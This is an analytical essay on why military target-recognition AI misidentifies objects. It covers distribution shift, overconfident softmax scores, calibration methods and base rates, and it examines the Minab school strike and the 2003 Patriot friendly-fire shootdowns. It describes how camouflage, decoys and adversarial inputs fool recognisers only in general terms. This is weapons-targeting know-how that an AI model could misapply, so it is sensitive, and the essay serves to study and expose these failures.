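The data a weapon receives in use can differ from its training data in two ways. Each kind of input may occur more or less often, which changes p(x), or an object that produces input x may be more or less likely to belong to class y, which changes p(y|x). Engineers call either change distribution shift.

In the simplest case, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this covariate shift. For example, a picture of a tank in snow differs from any taken in a desert, though the correct label is still "tank". The paper also lists faulty sensors as a cause, so a miscalibrated or blurred camera produces a distribution shift for the recogniser even when the battlefield has not changed.

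Covariate shift causes errors because training makes the recogniser accurate only where there were many examples. Write e(x) for the chance of a mistake on an input like x. The overall error rate is then:

error rate = sum of p(x) × e(x) over all inputs x

Suppose a recogniser makes mistakes on 2 percent of pictures of dry ground and 60 percent of pictures of snow (invented figures). If 1 percent of the test pictures show snow, its measured error rate is 2.6 percent. In a winter war where half the pictures show snow, the same recogniser has an error rate of 31 percent.

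A change in the mix of objects is harder to notice, because each object looks the same as before. Suppose that 60 percent of military lorries and 20 percent of civilian ones have a tarpaulin. If the training data has equal numbers of military and civilian lorries, 75 percent of the lorries with a tarpaulin are military. In a city with 19 civilian lorries for every military one, only about 14 percent are. Unless somebody corrects for the new mix, the recogniser will still score a lorry with a tarpaulin as 75 percent likely to be military.

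The meaning of a class can also change while the objects look the same. If only the enemy has a certain model of tank, developers may reasonably label every picture of it "hostile". Once friendly troops capture some of these tanks and drive them, a picture of one can show a friend. Adding more pictures with the old label would make the problem worse, so somebody has to revise the labels or add evidence from outside the picture, such as IFF.

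### Measured losses

Shaya's second experiment measured the effect of viewpoint by varying the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down at the ground. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR pictures from one angle and tested them on pictures from the others. Every training set had 230 pictures of each vehicle.

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
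|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

The networks were between 83 and 89 percent accurate at the angle they had trained on. Average accuracy across all the combinations Shaya tried fell to 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles didn't help, because it left fewer pictures at the angle that mattered most. Much more data at every angle might change the result, but Shaya did not test this.

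Adding steep-angle pictures of only some vehicles made the network worse at recognising the rest. Shaya trained it on pictures of 30 vehicles at both 15 and 60 degrees, but of another 10 only at 15 degrees. In tests at 60 degrees, it recognised those 10 vehicles 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when it had no training pictures of any vehicle at 60 degrees. It misidentified 89.5 percent of their pictures as one of the other 30 vehicles. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to associate the look of a steep angle with those 30 vehicles. An operator would probably not notice the gap, since the network still identified the 30 vehicles correctly 69 percent of the time.

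Changes in terrain have made military recognisers much less accurate. Some of Maven's recognisers succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book. The software also had trouble in Ukraine with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

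Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His estimate doesn't come from a controlled test, but he sells semi-autonomous drones and has little reason to exaggerate their failures.

The evidence on new sensors is weaker. Manson describes an attempt to move Maven's software from satellite pictures to drone cameras, with a large amount of new data on Chinese ships. The software sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but she reports that target recognition on these drones has not succeeded. She also blames late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so the change of sensor may account for only part of the failure.

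### Deceptive inputs

An opponent can cause a distribution shift on purpose. Camouflage changes what a target looks like. Decoys don't change how real tanks look, but they make it less likely that an object that looks like a tank is one. A weapon that attacks a decoy may only waste a missile, but it could also harm any civilians nearby.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a recogniser give the wrong answer, often in a way that would not fool a person. It can exploit any pattern the recogniser relies on, including ones its developers don't know about. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives a civilian example, in which researchers altered a 35 mph speed limit sign and caused a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85 mph. The same technique could hide a real target or make a harmless object look like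 one.

The article draws on a report by Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Soldiers can watch for a mistake that appeared in testing, such as a camera confusing trees with people. If testing missed the mistake, they have no reason to doubt the machine until after it has fired. Opponents have good reason to look for mistakes that testing missed. One possible defence is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data.

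### Where Maven's 60 percent comes from

People often say that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Military Times repeated these figures in March 2026, adding that Maven's rate falls below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. It credited the numbers to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) carried the opening of that report on 29 February 2024, so the tests are more than two and a half years old.

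According to a summary of the Bloomberg report *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the analysts worked with the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and the software did worse elsewhere. Neither the summary nor Military Times explains how many pictures the testers used, or whether the analysts and the software saw the same ones. The 60 percent figure is not a fixed property of Maven or a measure of its accuracy in the 2026 war with Iran.

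An older figure of 60 percent is easy to confuse with this one. In December 2017, a few days into a trial in the Middle East, Maven's software correctly identified about 60 percent of the people, cars and buildings in video from a small ScanEagle drone. After just over a week and several software updates, it identified about 80 percent, according to a Defense One article reposted by UAS Vision.

Manson's account of the early years is less favourable. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) summarises her book and reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at first. The two accounts may use different measures. If there are 100 tanks and the software finds 60 of them but also marks 90 rocks as tanks, it has found 60 percent of the tanks and 60 percent of its detections are wrong. A single accuracy figure can hide this difference, and the false detections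 could endanger people near the rocks.

Evidence published since 2024 has not settled how accurate Maven is now. The Economist's review reports that long after the software arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, an area 20 kilometres by 20 would contain 4,000 false detections. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the U.S. government, is much more positive. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the agency's achievements improving the accuracy of its Maven models to meet or exceed human performance. Outsiders would need to see the test and its results to compare this claim with the 60 percent.

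All these figures concern object recognition. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the Maven programme, which includes automated target recognition, from the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by Palantir. The platform combines data from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. A target can therefore pass through "Maven" without any software recognising it in a picture.

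### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Military Times gives a toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

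The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American records still listed the site as military. As in the example of the captured tanks, information that was once correct had become wrong. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge, thinks the missiles were almost certainly aimed at stored coordinates. If so, the strike did not depend on a recogniser mistaking a school for a barracks, and even a perfect one on board would have helped only if it had been tasked with checking what was there.

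By 2017, builders appear to have finished the walls and entrances separating the school from the base, and a satellite picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

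Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing the New York Times, reports that targeting officials relied on satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. But the walls and the pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the pictures were older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody understood what they meant.

#### A human database failure

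Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that staff choose in advance, and that it probably came from a list built up over decades. The military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have checked the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing new pictures with old ones, they had little reason to doubt the record.

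On this reading, more automation might have prevented the strike. Software can compare satellite pictures pixel by pixel, and even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The 2019 note supports Albergotti's case because the failure to connect it to the database came years before the war.

#### Reliance on AI-enabled targeting

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave Bloomberg a broader explanation. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Staff loaded the school site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut the time spent on target lists from hours in past conflicts to several minutes.

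The officials said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter.

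The officials also blamed cuts to the teams that assess the risk to civilians. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the site. The reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory, and nobody knows whether one would have caught the mistake.

These two explanations are compatible. The record was wrong before anyone loaded it into Maven, but the software may have made people less likely to question it, and it let them process far more targets in the time they had. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation than Albergotti's and spoke months later, so their account of how staff used Maven deserves more weight. But they were also anonymous and said they could not share everything they knew.

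#### What the investigation has not answered

In July 2026, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 21 September the Pentagon had still not published them, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. By then, UN investigators had concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

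The public still doesn't know whether Central Command carried out "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite pictures, or how much Maven's ranking influenced the choice of the school site for the first day. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The unpublished report may show whether staff looked at the site again and failed to recognise a school, or approved the old record because they thought the software had already checked it.

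## Why wrong identifications come with high confidence

A recogniser usually gives each identification a percentage for how likely it is to be right. This confidence often stays high even when the pictures are unlike the training data, so it can fail to warn the operator not to rely on the answer.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the U.S. Air Force, described in 2021. An experimental target recogniser performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the recogniser was now right about 25 percent of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data,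 not the algorithm.

The story rests on Simpson's word alone, because the article cites no test report and doesn't give the number of pictures. The 90 percent figure was the recogniser's own estimate, not a measured success rate, and Simpson's wording doesn't make clear whether it was an average confidence or the share of cases in which confidence was high. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from his account which change caused the fall. Simpson described a change of data in a test, not a trial in the field, although Military Times later wrote that the system had scored 25 percent in "real conditions". The fall is easy to believe, since Shaya's radar networks dropped to 22 percent when the viewing angle changed from 15 to 60 degrees.

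### How scores become percentages

A recogniser first computes a score for each class on its list. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts them to percentages. Write z₁ to z_K for the scores of K classes and e for the constant 2.718…:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Raising e to the power of a score always gives a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. Here is an invented example with three classes:

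| Class | Score | e^score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | 4 | 54.6 | 84.4% |
| Lorry | 2 | 7.4 | 11.4% |
| Bus | 1 | 2.7 | 4.2% |

The recogniser reports a missile launcher with 84 percent confidence.

Now suppose the picture shows a combine harvester, which is not on the list. It matches all three classes badly and gets scores of −1, −3 and −4. Softmax again gives 84.4, 11.4 and 4.2 percent, because it depends only on the differences between the scores, which haven't changed. The percentages have to add up to 100 even when the object belongs to none of the classes. So the 84 percent means only that a launcher fits better than a lorry or a bus, and it doesn't show that all three fit badly.

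Developers can add an "other" class, but they have to train it on examples, and they can't collect examples of everything a weapon might encounter. Some detectors score each class separately, so their percentages don't have to add up to 100. Such a detector can give an unfamiliar object a low score in every class, but it may still score it high in one.

Radar recognisers have this problem too. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) tested whether confidence could reveal ships of a class the recogniser had not been trained on. Softmax confidence scores were often little better than chance at separating these ships from those of familiar classes.

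### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common kind of network can become more confident as its input moves further from the data it was trained on. These networks use units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every score changes linearly with the input.

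There are only finitely many regions, so an input that keeps moving away from the training data in one direction eventually enters a region that goes on forever. The scores there change at constant rates, so the gaps between them keep growing. In the example above, the launcher's score was 2 and 3 points ahead of the others. If both gaps triple, to 6 and 9 points, confidence in "launcher" rises from 84 to 99.7 percent, even though the input is now less like the training data. Hein and colleagues showed that confidence approaches 100 percent in almost every direction.

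The theorem does not directly cover pictures, because pixel brightness has a maximum. The paper therefore also includes experiments. A network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 95 percent on new pictures of the same kinds. Its average confidence was still 80 percent on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten kinds, and 83 percent on random noise.

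The researchers then retrained the network to give low confidence on noise. Its confidence fell to 10 percent on noise, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and to 26 percent on house numbers. But on photographs from a collection of 100 other kinds of object, it was unchanged at 76 percent. The method worked best on pictures that looked nothing like the training data. A civilian vehicle that resembles a launcher is closer to the photographs, where retraining did not lower the network's confidence.

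### Measuring confidence calibration

A recogniser has good confidence calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For every confidence p:

P(correct | stated confidence p) = p

If a recogniser's confidence is well calibrated, 80 of every 100 identifications it makes with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Sensor calibration is a separate property that concerns the measurements that go into the recogniser.

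Few identifications will have a confidence of exactly 80 percent, so testers sort them into bins of similar confidence. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. If bin b holds n_b of the n identifications, then:

ECE = sum of (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b| over all bins

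Suppose a tester has 100 identifications in two bins:

| Identifications | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 48 (80%) | 15 points |
| 40 | 60% | 28 (70%) | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 percentage points. The recogniser is overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the bottom one, but the formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the two gaps can't cancel out. A tester who compared only the overall averages, 81 percent confidence and 76 percent accuracy, would find a gap of 5 points and think the recogniser much better calibrated than it is.

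A low ECE doesn't make a recogniser useful. If 90 percent of the vehicles in an area are civilian, software that ignores the picture and always answers "civilian, 90 percent" has an ECE of zero and never finds a launcher. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) warns about trivial solutions of this kind. ECE also depends on how testers choose the bins and is unreliable on small test sets.

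Detectors have to find objects as well as classify them, so they need a slightly different measure of calibration. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) compares a detector's confidence with the share of its detections that match a real object. Objects that the detector misses have no confidence score, so this comparison leaves them out. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied. A detector could therefore be perfectly calibrated on the trucks it reports and give no information about whether there are people beside them.

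### How training causes overconfidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the image networks of the time were much more confident than accurate. They explain this through the loss function that training is designed to reduce. The usual one for classification is −ln(p), where p is the confidence the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 at 90 percent confidence and 0.010 at 99 percent. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident about them. Higher confidence would increase the loss on misclassified pictures, but hardly any of those are left in the training set. When the network misclassifies new pictures, it does so with the same high confidence.

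In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, the last phase of training reduced the share of wrong answers on test pictures from 29 to 27 percent but made the network's probabilities less accurate. A developer who chose the version with the best accuracy would have chosen the overconfident one. On a collection of pictures with 100 classes, a network with 110 layers had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 16.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for an older design with five layers. Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence to larger networks but did not claim to have proved the cause.

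### Temperature scaling

The same paper popularized a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides every score by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 in the first example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the percentages become 63, 23 and 14. Developers choose T by trying values on labelled pictures held back from training and keeping the value that gives the lowest loss. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

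Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order, so the recogniser gives the same answers, including the wrong ones, and only the percentages change.

Temperature scaling assumes that the recogniser's inputs in use will be similar to the pictures used to choose T. Suppose that in the desert, identifications with a raw confidence of 95 percent are right 80 percent of the time, so developers choose a T that turns 95 into 80. In snow, identifications with the same raw confidence might be right only 40 percent of the time, but the software will still display 80 percent, because T was chosen without any pictures of snow. Temperature scaling also doesn't prevent the problem that Hein and colleagues described. It divides the gaps between scores by a constant, but those gaps grow without limit as inputs get further from the training data, so confidence still approaches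 100 percent, though at a greater distance.

Ovadia and colleagues tested the assumption by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to photographs at five strengths. With temperature scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) was low for mild distortions but rose a lot for strong ones. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, stayed better calibrated, and five networks gave most of the benefit. They also tested networks trained on handwritten digits with pictures of other things, and most of the methods they compared still produced highly confident predictions.

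*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports the same loss of calibration. In a test on pictures of digits, the expected calibration error rose from about 1.5 percent on the kinds of picture used in training to 16.2 percent on a different collection.

### Newer vision models

Vision models have changed since 2017, and the newest ones are not always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web. The recent models were underconfident on familiar pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2 percent accurate but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 percent, mostly because its confidence was too low.

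When tested on corrupted images, the recent models became less accurate, but their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell. The models had been underconfident on the original images, and distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which narrowed the gap. In a weapon, underconfidence is a much better fault than overconfidence.

Recalibration can remove that margin. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar pictures from 9.4 to 1.6 percent, but it raised the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 3.4 points on the most heavily corrupted pictures. A developer who tested only on familiar pictures would have good reason to apply the correction. The good results on web photographs also did not carry over fully to medical images, where the type of network mattered more than how recent it was.

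Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, ran a broader comparison of 420 models across eight tasks. They used real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras, instead of artificial blur. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles also improved calibration.

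For single models, the best remedy was to include some unrelated photographs of textures when fitting the correction, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration pictures. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures, but it often made calibration worse on familiar data. For ensembles, it often made calibration worse both under shift and on familiar data. Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence, but they have to accept somewhat worse performance on the test that customers are most likely to see.

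Choosing a calibration method is also difficult. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven methods for medical models that combine images and text, first on familiar data and then on data from elsewhere. For most models tested on photographs of the retina, the two rankings were unrelated or partly reversed. If the same is true of target recognisers, the method that performed best in a desert test would be no better in snow than one picked at random.

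### Object detectors in bad weather

The closest public evidence on the detectors a weapon might carry comes from driverless-car research. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection performance fell by up to 63 percent at night. Confidence matched accuracy best in the YOLO family of detectors, which find and classify objects in a single pass. The bad-weather pictures came from a different collection, and the test included no clear-weather pictures from that collection, so it can't separate the effects of weather and light from those of new cameras and places. The paper therefore goes too far in attributing the losses entirely to weather and light.

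Good calibration would not help a detector find the objects it misses in bad weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration made detectors' confidence scores more accurate on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detectors worse at locating objects. It also discusses work by Oksuz and colleagues, whose detector's failures in conditions unlike its training data were mostly missed objects. Both groups chose their confidence cut-offs using familiar data, so neither could guarantee how many objects a detector would miss in new conditions.

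Temperature scaling's main weakness is that it applies the same correction to every input. Beemelmanns and colleagues try to fix this by adjusting the temperature for each detection, based on how closely the network's internal representation of it matches those of correctly detected objects in the training data. They report better calibration than with the standard corrections on both familiar and shifted data, for a camera-based detector and for one that uses LiDAR (laser ranging). The method depends on the network representing unfamiliar objects differently from familiar ones, which it may not do for a decoy or a harvester that resembles a launcher.

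When a detector searches for whatever an operator types, its confidence can also depend on the wording. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of such detectors in agriculture, notes that the same object in the same picture can get a confidence of 0.78 with one wording and 0.15 with another. At least one of these numbers must be a poor guide to whether the detection is right.

None of these studies tested a fielded weapon. They show that the kind of failure Simpson described is common, but the 65-point gap between confidence and accuracy in Simpson's story is far larger than the average errors most of them report.

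### When hostile tracks are rare

Even a recogniser with very low error rates can be wrong about most of the tracks it flags as hostile. Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, and that the recogniser flags 99 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and the recogniser flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 tracks that are not hostile. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged tracks are hostile, or about 9 percent. As a formula:

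P(hostile | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The recogniser classifies 99 percent of all tracks correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99 percent accurate, even though about 10 in every 11 of its alarms are false.

The share of tracks that are hostile before the recogniser examines them is called the base rate. Changing it changes what a flag means, even if the recogniser's error rates stay the same:

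| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Developers often test recognisers on collections with similar numbers of each class, as in the first row. If the recogniser attaches 99 percent confidence to each flag, that confidence is perfectly calibrated for flagged tracks in the test. In a sky where 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, a flag with the same confidence is right 9 percent of the time, because the mix of objects has changed, as with the lorries and their tarpaulins.

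Software can correct for this if it is given the base rate, but in a war nobody knows the base rate exactly, and it can change within minutes. During a missile raid, most of the fast objects in one part of the sky may be hostile. An hour later, the fast objects there may all be friendly aircraft returning to base. An operator who learned to trust the flags during the raid would then be trusting them when any flag marking an object as hostile would be wrong.

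Reducing false alarms enough to make a flag reliable is hard. For 90 percent of flagged tracks to be hostile when only 1 in 1,000 of all tracks is, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about 1 in 9,000 of the others, instead of 1 in 100. If the weapon also required a second recogniser with the same error rates to flag the track, the share of flagged tracks that are hostile would rise from 9 to 91 percent, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, for example because a friendly jet's steep descent fools both, the second flag adds no evidence, and the chance that the track is hostile is still 9 percent.

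## From a wrong identification to a launch

A wrong identification does harm only when a weapon or its crew acts on it. Whether firing makes sense depends on how likely the target is to be hostile and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Decision theory combines these factors in a formula. The formula helps explain how Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003 and why a driverless car failed to brake for a pedestrian in 2018.

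### The firing threshold

Write p for the probability that a track is hostile, C_FP for the cost of attacking something harmless (a false positive) and C_FN for the cost of letting a real threat through (a false negative). Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Firing is a mistake only if the track is not hostile, which has probability 1 − p, and holding fire is a mistake only if it is hostile:

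expected cost of firing = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of holding fire = p × C_FN

Firing is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is:

fire if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so doubling the harm from both doesn't change it. An interceptor that might miss raises the threshold, because firing then prevents less harm.

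The threshold is the probability that a target is hostile above which attacking it would lead to fewer expected deaths than holding fire. In one invented case, a battery protects a barracks. A missile that got through would kill 50 people, and a wrongful launch would kill the two crew of a friendly jet. The threshold is 2/(2 + 50), or 3.8 percent. In another invented case, a drone has found a lorry that may be a missile launcher. Attacking a civilian lorry on that road would kill 10 people, while letting a real launcher go would lead to one death on average, because other forces would probably find it later. The threshold is 10/(10 + 1), or 91 percent.

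The rule works only if p is right. Suppose both recognisers are overconfident:

| | Barracks | Lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3.8% | 91% |
| Confidence displayed | 99% | 95% |
| True probability | 1% | 60% |
| Expected deaths from firing | 1.98 | 4.0 |
| Expected deaths from holding fire | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In both cases the displayed confidence is above the threshold and the true probability is below it, so the weapon fires when holding fire would be several times less deadly. The high threshold gives the civilians near the lorry little protection, because an overconfident recogniser easily reports confidence above it.

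A low threshold leads to many wrongful launches even when p is accurate. If hostile tracks are so rare that a flagged track has only a 9 percent chance of being hostile, then at the barracks firing still has a lower expected loss than holding fire, even though about ten of every eleven launches would be at something harmless.

Nobody on a Patriot crew calculates a firing threshold during an attack, and most people would hesitate to assign a value to a pilot's life. But classification criteria and rules of engagement (the orders on when a crew may fire) imply a threshold anyway, because they determine how much evidence is enough. Patriot's labels also don't show the probability that a target is hostile. An operator who accepts the label "hostile" without question acts as if that probability were 100 percent. That is above any threshold, so the harm a wrongful attack would do no longer affects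 the decision.

### Self-defence and short deadlines

Holding fire for a moment is different from never firing, since a crew that waits may learn more. Write q for the chance that waiting loses the last opportunity to shoot. If another look would settle what the object is, waiting does harm only when the track is hostile and the opportunity has gone. Its expected cost is p × q × C_FN, and the threshold for firing now becomes:

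C_FP / (C_FP + q × C_FN)

With several minutes left, q at the barracks might be 5 percent, and the threshold is then 44 percent. At the last moment q is 100 percent and the threshold is back to 3.8 percent. A track that did not justify a launch two minutes ago can therefore justify one now, even with no new information about it.

Self-defence lowers the threshold for firing by raising C_FN, the harm from failing to fire at a real threat. A hit by an anti-radiation missile could kill the crew and leave the troops they protect undefended. Self-defence rules also let a crew fire without asking headquarters. This saves time but bypasses people who might know that the track is friendly.

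The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Under these rules, if the software labelled a jet as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire at it on their own authority.

### The Tornado, 22–23 March 2003

RAF Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator. This happened at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, but the official record dates the accident 22 March because it uses a clock three hours behind.

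The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF interrogation and received no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Three kinds of evidence could have lowered their estimate of p. One was IFF, which the battery could use in an encrypted form, Mode 4, and a simpler one, Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The British board of inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. They might not have made much difference if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder, but they would have mattered if only Mode 4 was affected.

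The lack of a reply was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. If missiles never reply and 1 friendly aircraft in 100 fails to reply, silence multiplies the odds that an object is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by 100. If 1 in 10 fails to reply, silence multiplies those odds by only 10. A written criterion based only on whether a reply arrived doesn't account for this difference.

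The crew also lacked a wider picture of the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. It also suspected the poor connection had made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. If so, the late shipment was a common-cause failure that weakened two separate checks.

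The crew's only remaining way to get more evidence was to wait. The Tornado's flight path would have changed as it continued its approach, and the board found that the software would probably have reclassified it if the crew had delayed. They had trained to engage early and trust the system. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have allowed it to destroy their radar.

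The Tornado was following the speeds and heights that the coalition had prescribed for a return to Ali Al Salem, and its descent met Patriot's broad missile criteria. Whoever wrote those procedures had not considered where the batteries were and how far their missiles could reach. There was a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the Tornado's crew did not know theirs had failed.

British and American officials emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the battery had followed its procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). He listed the wide criteria and the rules of engagement alongside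 the transponder, and said the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

The British account is more useful for preventing another accident. In a campaign of 41,000 sorties, some transponders will fail, so a system that is safe only when every transponder works will eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft. The mistaken launch is also evidence against the rules, because the crew made it by following them.

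### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which prevented a launch even with the system in automatic mode. Hawley explains what this meant in practice:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
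| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

An order to ready the launchers is harmless in the top row, but in the bottom row it removes the only barrier to firing.

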